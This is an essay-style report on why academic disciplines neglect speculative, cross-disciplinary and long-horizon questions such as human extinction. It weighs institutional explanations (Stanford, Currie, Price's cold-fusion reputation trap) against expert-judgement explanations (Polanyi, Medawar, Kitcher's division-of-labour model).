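# Why academic disciplines neglect speculative, cross-disciplinary, long-horizon questions

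## What it means for a discipline to neglect a question

Researchers in academic disciplines study some questions intensively and leave others almost untouched, and the amount of work does not always match how much the answer would matter. Many neglected questions are speculative, fall between fields, concern the far future, or would take decades to answer. Human extinction is a frequent example. Sociologists, philosophers and the few people who work on such questions disagree about why they are neglected. The reason matters because outsiders often treat experts' lack of interest in a claim as a sign that the claim is weak, and how far they should do so depends on why the experts aren't interested.

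### How a question gets into a discipline

In *In Defense of Disciplines* (2013), the sociologist Jerry Jacobs defines a discipline as a broadly accepted field of study with its own degree-granting department at a large number of universities. Age and prestige matter little under this definition. More than 850 American colleges and universities offered physics degrees in 2009, while only 87 offered astronomy and another 32 astrophysics, so Jacobs treats physics as a secure discipline and astronomy as a shakier one. Departments matter because they create a job market, in which they hire PhDs trained by other departments of the same name. Stephen Turner, whose account Jacobs builds on, calls disciplines cartels because they shut out job-seekers trained elsewhere. He also sees a benefit in the arrangement, since people with the same training can judge one another's work.

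This judging continues throughout a researcher's career. In peer review, a journal editor sends a paper to a few other specialists, who advise on whether to publish it. Agencies that award research grants mostly rely on some version of peer review too. Good verdicts bring credit, the recognition by peers that brings researchers jobs, grants and standing. University managers can do little to override the process, so a dean who wants more work on some question cannot simply order it. *Academic disciplines and the economic organization of higher education*, a conference paper, presents peer review by discipline as reducing administrators' direct control over hiring and promotion.

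A question enters a discipline when enough of its members expect credit for answering it. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1969 that each discipline ranks its topics and that ambitious scholars crowd towards the top, which leaves topics at the edges neglected. Campbell still wanted to keep disciplinary boundaries. Hodgson (2022), in *Donald T. Campbell on the institutions of scientific knowledge*, stresses that he thought they made specialisation possible even though they hindered new ideas. Funding can draw researchers towards lower-ranked topics. Raymond Mack, writing in the same 1969 volume as Campbell, conceded with some embarrassment that social scientists tend to follow funding, and gave the example of sociologists who took up medicine and poverty once grants appeared.

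### Speculative, cross-disciplinary and long-horizon questions

A question is speculative if present data and accepted methods can do little to settle it. Whether the universe is infinite is a speculative question, but it belongs to a single well-staffed field, cosmology. A cross-disciplinary question needs knowledge from several disciplines, but it need not be speculative. In the 1960s, for example, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran an experiment to find out how many links of acquaintance it takes to connect two strangers. By Milgram's account, communications specialists, city planners, historians and others all felt free to work on the problem because no discipline had yet claimed it.

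A question can be "long-horizon" because it is about the distant future or because answering it takes longer than grants and early-career posts last. Astrophysicists can use standard models of stars to work out when a brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable (in about a billion years), and this takes no longer than writing any other paper. But nobody now alive will see whether a claim about the far future came true, so a researcher who got it right may earn no more credit than one who got it wrong. Whether a child's diet affects health at seventy is an ordinary question for epidemiologists, who know how to study it, but the study takes most of a lifetime. Its results will come too late to help the researchers who started it find jobs.

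The features are separate but tend to occur together, and research on worst-case disasters shows why. This research covers global catastrophic risks, which threaten serious harm on a planetary scale, and existential risks, which threaten human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future potential. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, point out that such events are very rare or unprecedented, which leaves researchers little data and little chance to learn from the past. The lack of data makes the questions speculative. It also means that no discipline has a ready method or trains people in one, so researchers have to borrow from several. An event that has never happened can only lie in the future, perhaps a long way off. AI risk, the possibility that highly capable AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control,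 had all these features for most of its history.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that assessing existential risks also raises unsettled philosophical questions about how to value people who do not yet exist and how to reason from a historical record that only survivors can read. Biologists and engineers are not trained to answer either question.

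A question can have one of these features and still attract plenty of work. Education, for example, crosses disciplines, and researchers in psychology, sociology, anthropology, political science and economics have all written a lot about it. Jacobs cites education in arguing against Campbell, who depicted disciplines as tight clusters with gaps between them but never named an important topic that fell in a gap.

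### Neglect, silence and dissent

Campbell's omission is a real weakness, because neglect is easy to allege. In this report, a discipline neglects a question when it does far less research on it than the question's importance and tractability would warrant if the case for it were sound. Tractability is how much progress additional work would make. The definition is conditional because people usually disagree about whether the case is sound. Calling a question neglected in this sense therefore doesn't necessarily criticise the discipline. Scientists neglect astrology by this definition, for example, and they aren't wrong to do so.

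A discipline is silent on a question when its experts have published no work or opinion on it, whatever the cause, whereas dissent means that experts have examined the case for a claim and rejected it. Economics is close to silent on human extinction. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh says that economists have largely neglected the subject, which he finds odd in a discipline about choice under scarcity. He thinks this is because the standard tools suit small changes and risks that can be priced, but work badly for improbable, enormous events whose probabilities nobody knows. He cites a handful of economists who have studied extinction, several very recently, but does not report that the rest examined it and found it unimportant.

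In 2015 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel examined the arguments of Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about dangerous AI. According to *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), he found the arguments logical but thought that they confused the possible with the likely. Because he published his dissent, it became part of the literature. An expert who thinks about a claim for ten minutes, decides that it is hopeless and writes nothing leaves no such record, so outsiders can't tell that expert from one who has never heard of the claim.

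Some sociologists define gaps in research by who complains about them. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) uses its title phrase for research that is unfunded, incomplete or ignored, and that social movements or civil society groups often identify as deserving more work. This definition usefully specifies who judges that research is missing. But campaigners can be wrong about what deserves study, and a small literature may be the right size, so calling a question neglected requires a benchmark for how much research it should receive.

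Medicine has the best measure of neglect because it has a common unit of harm, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which adds up the years that people lose to illness, disability and early death. *Global distribution of research efforts* compares each disease area's share of the world's research papers from 1999 to 2021 with its share of DALYs. Cancers, neurological disorders and digestive diseases had a larger share of papers than of DALYs. Cardiovascular disease, respiratory infections and maternal and newborn disorders had a smaller share, while diabetes and kidney disease came out about even. Funding matches harm even less closely. *The persistence of very low correlations* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) compares US National Institutes of Health spending on 27 diseases with five measures of harm and finds R² values below 0.03, which means that each measure explains less than 3 per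 cent of the variation in funding.

But disease burden covers only the importance half of the benchmark. *Global disparities in dengue, climate, and extreme weather research*, a 2026 study, found only a modest link between a country's dengue burden and its output of papers. It lists national funding, scientific infrastructure, and the feasibility of the research among the other influences. An important disease may get few papers because nobody has a promising idea about it.

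There is no agreed unit for human extinction. One commenter on a forum summary of *The state of global catastrophic risk research* puts the yearly chance that nuclear war ends the species at about 6 in a trillion, against a guess of 5 in a million that the commenter attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord. The second figure is roughly 800,000 times the first. People who hold these two views could agree on how many papers exist and still disagree about whether that is too few.

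### Counting the papers

In the best-known attempt at a count, Bostrom searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, in August 2012 for "dung beetle", "star trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". Human extinction came last, and Bostrom called it striking that less important topics received so much more attention. A Popular Science writer, in *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity*, thought the complaint wrong-headed, since somebody will make a life's work of any topic that exists. That is partly fair, but it does not explain why the other topics received so much more attention. Bostrom concedes in an endnote that although studies of extinction as such are rare, a great deal of academic work bears on the individual risks, which weakens his comparison more.

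A 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on risks to humanity, shows how much a count of papers depends on the search. *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* reports that a Google Scholar search for work since 2018 returned 1,830 results for dung beetles and 449 for "human extinction". Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" raised the second count to 940, and adding asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts raised it to 1,180. Leaving out bare citations cut the dung beetle count to 1,080, below the count for extinction and related risks. But in a sample read for the post, all the dung beetle papers were about beetles, while many of the others had nothing to do with threats to humanity, so dung beetles still had more relevant papers. The post also offers a simple reason for the gap. A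 student who wants to study dung beetles can take some traps to a national park with a professor, while one interested in extinction finds few classes, few lists of open questions and few reliable methods.

Jehn and colleagues were far more thorough. On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, and found 3,437 documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They then grouped the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two works as similar when they cite the same references. They dropped works that shared almost no references with the rest, and clusters about unrelated subjects, such as the danger an illness poses to one patient. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters, including AI, climate change, pandemics and food security. The number published each year rose from around 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

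Some of that growth may reflect the spread of a label, because hardly anyone used the phrase "global catastrophic risk" before a 2008 book popularised it. But Jehn and colleagues report the same trend in a separate collection that researchers tagged by hand for relevance. The growth looks real but small. Jacobs puts the number of peer-reviewed journals at about 28,000, so 150 documents a year, including books, is one for every 180 or so journals.

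The growth also does not show that disciplines took up the subject. Many of the most prolific authors worked at a few dedicated bodies, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed. Philanthropists have given such institutions hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Democratising Risk*. The field has no journal of its own and is far from being a discipline by Jacobs's definition. Jehn and colleagues found that when other fields mention these risks, they often do so as a point for discussion and not as the main subject. In 2013 Bostrom warned that new funds might go to minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods, at the expense of others such as machine superintelligence. That has not quite happened, as AI now accounts for around a quarter of each year's publications.

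The count misses a good deal of research, as its makers acknowledge. Researchers have studied nuclear war and nuclear winter for decades without using either search term, and the same is true of much work on ecological collapse and extreme climate change. The review even left out Jehn's own paper on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war because it didn't use the search terms. Technical work on AI safety often appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, and an earlier survey by Kirchner and colleagues found only a small fraction of it in conventional academic outlets. A low count is therefore weaker evidence of neglect for a topic like nuclear war, where an older research community has its own vocabulary, than for one like AI risk, where no such community existed. Even for AI risk, though, the count misses informal work.

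There are two competing explanations for any remaining shortfall. Academic institutions may cause it, because hiring, peer review, credit and grants favour work that falls within an established field and produces results soon, whatever the merits of the question. Or it may reflect expert judgement and a sensible division of cognitive labour (how a research community spreads its members over questions and approaches), with few people studying these questions because few could make progress on them.

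## The view that academic institutions cause the neglect

People who blame institutions think universities and funders now support research in ways that discourage unusual questions. The fullest historical case comes from the philosopher Kyle Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*. Scientists in the past often failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence of their day, and Stanford suspects that today's scientists do the same. Other philosophers had replied that modern scientific communities should miss fewer alternatives because they are much larger and better connected. Stanford answers that the biggest changes in how scientists work have made the problem worse.

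### Jobs, grants and big laboratories

Until the middle of the nineteenth century, most people who did science had private means, a patron or another job. Charles Darwin was a gentleman amateur and Gregor Mendel was a monk. Patrons sometimes interfered, but few knew enough to insist on a particular theory or method, and different patrons wanted different things. Professional scientists depend for their living on their colleagues' opinion of their work, which an amateur could ignore. Those colleagues mostly have similar training, so they tend to find the same projects misguided.

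After the Second World War, governments began to pay for much academic science through peer-reviewed grants for specific projects. Vannevar Bush, who in 1945 made the case for what became the US National Science Foundation (NSF), wanted scientists to choose their own subjects. Stanford thinks project grants restricted this freedom by changing when colleagues judge the work. A professor in 1900 had to impress colleagues with finished work but could choose how to produce it, whereas a grant applicant has to persuade them before starting. In 1980 the physicist Richard Muller complained that agencies practically expected a proposal to outline the discoveries it would lead to. Scientists often get round this by using one grant to try out the idea for the next. Stanford replies that they can't afford to do so unless the new idea is likely to win a grant.

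The growth of "big science", with its expensive equipment and large teams, added a hierarchy. The head of a laboratory has to win the grants that pay its students and junior researchers, so pursuing a strange idea puts their careers at risk too. The junior researchers also learn which projects grant panels like. The median age at which researchers with PhDs first led their own National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Scientists under 40 won more than half of the agency's competitive awards in 1980 and fewer than 17 per cent in 2003. Stanford follows the historian of science Thomas Kuhn in thinking that newcomers are the most likely source of radical ideas. Young scientists now wait longer for independence, but longer training may explain some of the delay, and nobody knows whether they would have done riskier work if they had gained independence sooner.

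Stanford also cites experiments on reviewers. In a 1977 study by Michael Mahoney, referees gave higher marks to a manuscript's methods and data presentation when its theoretical outlook matched their own. Resch, Ernst and Garrow found in 2000 that reviewers rated fictitious medical studies supporting conventional treatments above those supporting unorthodox treatments with equally strong evidence.

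Applicants seem to expect this. In one survey, two-thirds of NSF applicants agreed that the agency was unlikely to fund high-risk exploratory research because such proposals rarely get good reviews. Stanford admits that disappointed applicants may be blaming the system, so he puts more weight on administrators who share the complaint. Raynard Kington, then acting director of the NIH, said that its system was very good at keeping out bad research but probably discouraged transformative work. Even if applicants are wrong about reviewers, they never propose or write up some projects because they expect rejection. A funder's file of rejected applications would not include these projects.

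Stanford's argument doesn't apply directly to neglected questions, because a question about human extinction usually doesn't contradict reviewers' beliefs as an unorthodox theory does. A panel may still reject a proposal to study such a question because the applicant can't promise results by a method the panel trusts. But the experiments by Mahoney and by Resch's team tested how reviewers treat unwelcome conclusions, so they are weaker evidence about questions than about theories.

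Stanford doesn't want to abolish project grants, and he thinks modern communities are probably better than their predecessors at testing and applying theories. He would spend more on prizes and on grants to people instead of projects, and he accepts that this would pay for more work that achieves nothing. These changes might not remove all of the caution. Bedessem (2019), in *Two conceptions of the sources of conservatism in scientific research*, separates outside pressures, such as competition for funds, from sources of conservatism inherent in research itself. Changes to funding would leave the second kind in place.

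### Cold and hot searches

Adrian Currie's *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* builds on Stanford's history and examines when conservatism does harm. It treats research as a search through a space of possible solutions, as do philosophers who simulate scientists exploring a landscape. In a cold search, people work methodically through solutions close to those they already expect to succeed, while in a hot search they jump to distant ones. For example, most people asked to continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 will say 9, which is a cold search. Someone searching more widely might notice that the rule could be "1, then the odd prime numbers", which would make the next number 11.

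Currie thinks that incentives draw scientists to the same topics. The institutional argument depends on this convergence rather than on individual timidity, because a community of cautious scientists can still search widely if they start from scattered places and each explores a different area. Currie cites an estimate in *Nature* that only three or four in every hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post. Students who want one have good reason to choose a topic that future employers already respect. They also absorb a sense of which questions are legitimate while they learn their discipline's techniques. Crossing into another discipline takes extra effort, and the resulting papers tend to appear in journals that do less for a career. Currie offers all this as an informal argument and expects exceptions.

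He also says that nothing bad follows from it directly, since cold searching may be the best strategy in most cases. A field with reliable methods and plenty of unsolved problems close at hand can make steady progress by working through them. Hot searches waste much more effort and are worthwhile mainly when the familiar area has little to offer or nobody knows where to look.

Currie thinks that existential risk is such a case. Data are scarcest for new technologies, whereas asteroids and volcanoes leave geological traces that scientists can use to estimate how often disasters happen. The systems involved are also hard to isolate. An extreme solar flare, for example, could disable every satellite, temporarily strip away the ozone layer and kill the half million or so people who are in the air at any moment. To predict what would happen next, researchers would have to work out how failures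 in trade, transport, health care and politics would worsen one another. Nobody has a complete list of the risks, so researchers can't be sure in advance which disciplines to involve.

The scientists who know most about a new technology may have reason to keep quiet about its dangers. Currie points out that researchers and funders can quickly abandon a technology once it looks disreputable, so specialists who warn of its dangers may damage their own field.

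Currie calls a scientific community "well-adapted" when its incentives promote the results that people want from it, given the evidence and methods available. Scientists will adapt to almost any incentives, so Currie focuses on whether the incentives suit the problem. Rules that work well for testing drugs might work badly for studying existential risk. The institutional view therefore doesn't require academia to be broken in general, because peer review and disciplinary training could be good for most questions and still cause the neglect of a few.

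Some of Currie's own examples count against his view, however. He praises palaeontologists, geologists and archaeologists for speculating boldly about unique events from little evidence, and these are established disciplines with departments, grants and journals. In 2017 the palaeontologists Baron, Norman and Barrett published a proposal in Nature to redraw the first split in the dinosaur family tree, which researchers had accepted for more than a century. Currie presents this as a science becoming more creative. Ordinary institutions can evidently reward hot searches, at least when the work is recognisably part of the discipline. Such rewards may be harder to get for someone whose question belongs to no department.

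### The reputation trap

Some topics are also what the philosopher of science Huw Price calls "reputation traps", so disreputable that merely taking them seriously damages a researcher's standing. Price helped to found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), he recalls telling the astronomer Martin Rees, a co-founder, that scientists thought some of the centre's intended subjects were "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that this was why the project was important. They hoped that Cambridge's reputation would make the subjects more respectable.

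Price's main example is cold fusion. In March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop experiment. They used palladium electrodes loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. If they were right, they had found a new source of cheap, clean energy. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the result and most failed. Within months most physicists considered the claim disreputable as well as false.

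Price accepts that the failures to replicate cold fusion in 1989 justified doubt, but argues that the doubt should have been provisional, and that scientists should have been interested when other laboratories later reported positive results. Price says that they ignored these results because they considered cold fusion pseudoscience, and that they thought they knew this because of the 1989 failures. Anyone who tried to break this circle by examining the new evidence risked being treated as a crank too.

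Isolation also made cold fusion research worse. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) draws on a 1994 essay by the physicist David Goodstein, who had friends on both sides. Goodstein observed that cold fusion papers almost never appeared in refereed journals, so they missed the usual scrutiny. The researchers felt besieged and avoided criticising one another for fear of helping their enemies. As a result, crackpots flourished, which made outsiders even less willing to listen.

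Some scientists did face hostility for their interest in cold fusion. Julian Schwinger, a Nobel laureate in physics, submitted a theoretical paper on the subject to a leading journal in 1989, met what he described as contempt, and resigned from the American Physical Society. Rob Duncan, a physicist and senior administrator at the University of Missouri, examined an Israeli laboratory's experiments for a television programme in 2009 and concluded that the extra heat was real. An angry professor telephoned him afterwards and refused to discuss the data. Carl Gotzmer, chief scientist at a US Navy laboratory, has said that others who tried such work considered it "a career ender". Duncan's career continued, however, and he founded a cold fusion institute with $5.5 million of philanthropic money.

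Price thinks that reputation traps usually help science by protecting productive fields from distraction. A wrongly dismissed idea usually wins acceptance a few decades late, and little harm results. But when a wrong dismissal could be disastrous, Price argues, even an unlikely idea deserves attention. He applies this to new sources of clean energy and to warnings of catastrophe, and suggests that a 5 per cent chance of being real would be ample reason to take cold fusion seriously.

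An obvious reply is that scientists have good reason to stigmatise most disreputable ideas. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True answering Price, defers to the scientific consensus and adds that nobody has detected the gamma rays that fusion should produce. On this view, stigma saves time, because most scientists can't check every odd claim and rely on specialists who have. Price accepts that far more fringe proposals have failed than succeeded, and his critics accept that high stakes can justify attention to unlikely ideas. They disagree about the odds, which the critics put well below 5 per cent.

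Price's own forecasts have tended to support the critics. In 2015 he was impressed by Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working reactor, and later bet on Rossi and another inventor. By 2019 he had conceded that Rossi had not delivered and that there was evidence of dishonesty. In 2022 he gave at least 80 per cent credence to the claims of Clean Planet, a Japanese company that was then expected to bring its technology to market in 2023. In 2026 Messinger and colleagues, two of whom work on a government-funded cold fusion project, still described a working prototype as a future possibility.

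The best test of cold fusion so far came from Google, which from 2015 funded about 12 projects involving some 30 researchers. They reported in Nature in 2019 that they had found no evidence of it. They also could not create the conditions that its supporters consider most favourable, so they did not rule it out. This is good evidence against cold fusion because the researchers had money, sound methods and good reason to want a positive result. It is weaker evidence that the stigma was useful, since physicists could have been right about cold fusion and still wrong to punish people for checking.

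Experts who examined cold fusion were less dismissive than its reputation suggests. In 1989 a US Department of Energy panel recommended against special funding but supported modest grants for careful experiments. When the department asked 18 reviewers to look again in 2004, a third were at least somewhat convinced by the evidence for nuclear reactions. Nearly all the reviewers agreed that agencies should consider well-designed proposals, though researchers in the field complain that funding remained hard to get. The 2004 reviewers worked from a survey by cold fusion researchers, which may have made them more favourable. Even so, their verdict was far from calling the field pseudoscience, and it did nothing to improve the field's reputation.

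### What the institutional view predicts

If institutions cause the neglect, capable researchers should privately rate some questions highly while working on others, and those with little to lose, such as Schwinger, should speak up more often than those looking for jobs. If expert judgement causes it, private and public opinions should roughly agree. An anonymous survey could in principle tell the two apart, but cold fusion suggests that stigma can also stop people from looking at a subject at all. Until he saw the data in 2009, Duncan too assumed that the subject had been discredited, so he had no favourable opinion to hide. Curtis Berlinguette, a chemist who led the Google-funded team's paper, says that before 2015 he didn't know enough about cold fusion to have an opinion. A survey would not separate inherited scepticism from considered disagreement.

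The view also predicts that unconventional or cross-disciplinary work will be penalised even when it is as good as its rivals. Resch's team tested this for therapies by holding the evidence equal. A critic could answer that some of the penalty is reasonable, because reviewers who already have strong grounds for doubting a therapy should demand more evidence for it. This defence is weaker for a proposal that is unusual only in combining two respectable fields. The prediction is harder to test on real proposals, because the people who judge their quality are usually the same kind of reviewers whose fairness is in question.

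Finally, if institutions cause the neglect, researchers should take up a topic quickly once it gains money or respectability. If they had stayed away because they had no promising ideas, a famous sponsor should make little difference. After Google's work on cold fusion became public, the European Union awarded two grants worth about €4 million and €5.7 million. Gotzmer's laboratory assembled a group of US government laboratories to investigate, and he said the Nature paper prompted the effort. ARPA-E, an American agency that funds risky energy research, later gave about $10 million to eight projects. Google's researchers had not found cold fusion, so their reputation probably mattered more than their results, although a NASA team's 2020 report of fusion inside metals also encouraged the Navy group.

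If researchers move quickly into a neglected field once it has funding, that alone doesn't show that institutions caused the neglect, because researchers will also follow money into a bad question. Their results are better evidence. If specialists elsewhere start to use their findings, institutions were probably holding back worthwhile work. If the newcomers find nothing and leave, the earlier neglect was probably sensible. Google's researchers developed better instruments for measuring heat and learned more about metals that absorb hydrogen, but they didn't find a new source of energy.

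## The view that neglect reflects expert judgement and a sensible division of labour

Physicists who ignored cold fusion after 1989 probably avoided decades of fruitless work. Defenders of academic institutions think a lot of neglect is like this. Experts can often tell that a question can't be answered with the methods they have, and a community with a limited number of researchers achieves more by putting most of them where progress is likely. If so, some important questions will have almost nobody working on them at any given time, even when researchers are allocated sensibly.

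### The authority of scientific opinion

The classic defence comes from the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares scientists to people assembling a very large jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes a share of the pieces away to work on alone, few of them will fit together. The group does much better when everyone works in sight of the others, because each piece fitted shows the rest where another might go. Scientists do the same by reading one another's results and choosing their next problem accordingly. Each looks for a problem hard enough to demand all their ability but easy enough to solve. On this view, a large and interesting question can go unstudied because nobody can yet make progress on it by building on existing results.

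Scientists also decide together what counts as good work. Polanyi says a contribution must be plausible, original and valuable, and its value depends on its accuracy, its importance to the rest of science and the interest of its subject. Rewarding originality encourages scientists to challenge accepted beliefs, while the demand for plausibility limits how far they can go. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments in which hydrogen atoms seemed to give a metal wire astonishing amounts of energy. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no mistake, but none believed the result or thought the experiments worth repeating. Polanyi thinks they lost nothing by ignoring them.

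Polanyi argues that although no scientist understands more than a small part of science, scientists can form a joint opinion about all of it because each can judge the fields next to their own. These overlapping judgements keep standards roughly equal from astronomy to medicine, so funders can move money from fields that yield little to "growing points" where good work is accumulating. Polanyi admits that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work for a time, but says that these risks "have to be taken" because otherwise cranks would fill the journals.

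Polanyi had taken the risk himself. As a young chemist in Hungary, he developed a theory of adsorption, the gathering of gas molecules on a solid surface. He thought the surface attracted molecules from some distance and could hold a thick layer of them. The American chemist Irving Langmuir proposed a single layer held by short-range bonds, and most chemists sided with Langmuir, partly because nobody knew of a force that could act as Polanyi's theory required. When Polanyi defended the theory in Berlin before Albert Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber, they rejected it, and he later said that his career barely survived. In 1930 the physicist Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain a force of the right kind, but the theory regained its standing only after the Second World War.

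Polanyi argued in *Science* in 1963 that science needs an orthodoxy which allows only limited dissent, and that dissenters must accept serious risks. This is a striking position for someone who had been right about the theory, though his distinguished later career in other parts of chemistry may have made it easier to forgive his critics. His defence fits the original rejection well, since the theory did clash with the physics of the day, but it fits the delay after 1930 less well, because the main objection had gone by then.

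Polanyi also took part in a committee's attempt to correct neglect. In 1945 the body that distributed government money to British universities worried that the universities were filling posts according to fashion, so it asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to list subjects that deserved more support. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. One recommendation, for a strong school of analytic chemistry, never reached him at Manchester, where he was a professor of chemistry. The exercise ended within about a year and changed almost nothing. Polanyi concluded that universities should appoint the best scientist available, whatever the field. Manchester had done this with its physics chair, and each successive professor had brought a speciality that was rare at the time.

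This is a single failure, described by a man who had opposed the project from the start. The Royal Society also gave the work to committees that each covered one main division of science, so a subject between divisions had no committee to speak for it. Still, some of Britain's leading scientists struggled to name neglected subjects when asked, and Donald Campbell had the same difficulty when he wrote about gaps between disciplines.

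Polanyi's defence works less well for questions like human extinction. His criteria measure scientific merit, and he thought it impossible to steer research towards public welfare because nobody can foresee how people will use a discovery. On a BBC programme in January 1945, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for relativity. The first atomic bombs exploded a few months later. But someone studying a threat to humanity already knows what the answer would be for. Scientific opinion could therefore work exactly as Polanyi describes and still leave such a question unstudied, however much the answer matters to the public.

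### Soluble problems

The biologist Peter Medawar gave a simpler reason for leaving important questions alone. In 1964 he reviewed a book on creativity by the writer Arthur Koestler, who had complained that scientists avoid big, hard questions. Medawar replied that research, like politics, is a practical business, and called it "the art of the soluble". *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* (Taylor, 1991) quotes more of the passage, in which Medawar argues that good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve, because their job is to solve problems. He thought this was why some of the most important problems in biology had not yet reached the research agenda.

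The strongest reason to expect a healthy discipline to neglect speculative questions is that its researchers may not know how to make progress on them. A biologist can agree that a problem is enormously important and still have no idea how to start working on it. Assigning fifty people to the problem would leave them equally stuck and take them away from problems on which they could have made progress.

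But somebody has to make the problems soluble. Medawar defined research as making difficult problems soluble by finding ways to get at them, in a remark collected in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Sir Peter B. Medawar*. A researcher may spend ten years on that without getting results. Medawar also observed that no scientist is admired for failing at a problem beyond their competence. This remark concerns credit as much as solubility, and it suggests that scientists might avoid a difficult problem even when the community would gain from having a few people try.

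### How many people should work on an unlikely idea

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher turns this worry into a mathematical model. He also gives a historical case for having a few people work on unlikely ideas. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their persistence, even if most geologists were reasonable to reject the theory on the evidence they had.

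He then imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs or guess at the structure by building models. Everyone agrees that the photographs give any one chemist a better chance, so every chemist uses them. However, only model-building would have worked, so they still haven't found the structure. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the group would have done better if a few had built models.

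To find out how many, Kitcher gives each method a chance of success that rises with the number of people using it and then levels off. In one version the chance is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where n is the number of researchers, p is the ceiling the chance approaches as n grows, and k sets how quickly it gets there. If k is 0.05, each additional researcher closes about 5 per cent of the remaining gap, and 14 researchers bring the chance halfway to the ceiling. If k is 0.02, it takes 35.

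Suppose that 100 researchers choose between two programmes, A and B, with ceilings of 0.9 and 0.1, and that a success in either is equally valuable. Kitcher assumes that rival methods can't both succeed, so he adds the two chances together and looks for the split that makes the total as large as possible. The same sum works if A and B are separate questions, each worth answering for its own sake, which is closer to the situation of a neglected question. The total is largest when moving one more person in either direction would no longer help. For N researchers, this happens when the number in A is

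n = (kN + ln p_A − ln p_B) / 2k.

With k = 0.05, the formula gives about 72 people in A and 28 in B. If all 100 were in A, the last to join would add only 0.0003 to the total, while the first to move to B would add 0.0049. In the slower case, k = 0.02, the formula gives 105 people in A, more than there are, so the best policy is to put all 100 there and neglect B completely. The last to join A would still add 0.0025, while a lone researcher in B would add only 0.0020.

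Kitcher next replaces the public-spirited chemists with selfish ones who want a prize. If a programme succeeds, everyone working in it has an equal chance of winning, so a researcher's expected reward is the programme's chance of success divided by the number of people in it. This can help the community, because a crowded programme offers each member less, so some will leave for one with fewer people. When k is large, the selfish researchers divide themselves roughly in proportion to the ceilings, or 90 to 10 in this example. But Kitcher notes in a footnote that the result fails if the weaker programme's prospects are too small.

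At k = 0.05, the expected rewards in B are too small to attract or keep researchers. If everyone works in A, each researcher can expect 0.0089 of a prize, and anyone who moved to B would expect only 0.0049, so nobody moves. If the community started at the best split, with 72 in A and 28 in B, those in B would expect 0.0027 each and could get about 0.012 by moving to A, so B would empty. The total chance of success would then fall from 95.1 per cent to 89.4 per cent.

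| How quickly effort pays off (k) | Value of success in B | Best split, A to B | Split if researchers seek equal shares of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | same as A | 100 to 0 | 100 to 0 |
| 0.05 | same as A | 72 to 28 | 100 to 0 |
| 0.5 | same as A | 52 to 48 | 90 to 10 |
| 0.02 | ten times A | 47 to 53 | 100 to 0 |

An outsider would see a programme with nobody in it in both of the first two rows. The researchers are right to stay away in the first row, but in the second, competition for credit keeps them out of a programme that should have 28 people. To tell the cases apart, the outsider would need to know how quickly work on B would pay off, which may be unknown until some people have tried it. With these ceilings, the credit system wrongly keeps people out of B whenever k is between about 0.022 and 0.094.

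The last row assumes that success in B is worth ten times as much as success in A but earns researchers no extra credit. In that case 53 people should work on B, even though effort produces results slowly, and still nobody does. The first person should move to B once it is only about a quarter more valuable than A. If credit also rose tenfold, selfish researchers would settle at a split of about 44 to 56, close to the best one. So in this model ambition is not generally to blame. The harm comes when credit doesn't reflect value, as may easily happen if the benefits of an answer arrive after the researcher has retired.

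None of this shows that speculative questions deserve more people. The calculation depends on B's value multiplied by its chance of success, so if success is worth ten times as much but is only a tenth as likely, the best split is again 100 to 0. Disputes about the value of work on existential risk are often about one of these two numbers.

The best split also depends on the size of the community. With 1,000 researchers instead of 100, k = 0.02 and equal values, it is about 555 to 445, because A soon gains little from more researchers. Real disciplines have thousands of members, so this seems to weaken the defence of neglect. A defender can reply that a real discipline has hundreds of promising programmes, most of which could still use many more researchers. The defence therefore depends on researchers having plenty of better things to work on, which is plausible in a fast-moving science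 but less so in a field that has long worked on the same few problems.

Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people join. A scientist then gains nothing by being the only one to switch to such a method, so a large community can all stay with one method when dividing between two would be better. He suggests that laboratory heads could solve this by moving a whole group at once. The head of a big laboratory may discourage odd ideas, as Stanford fears, but is also one of the few people who can give an odd idea a serious trial. If a question needs many researchers before it yields results, the failure of two or three to make progress is weak evidence about its prospects.

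### The priority rule

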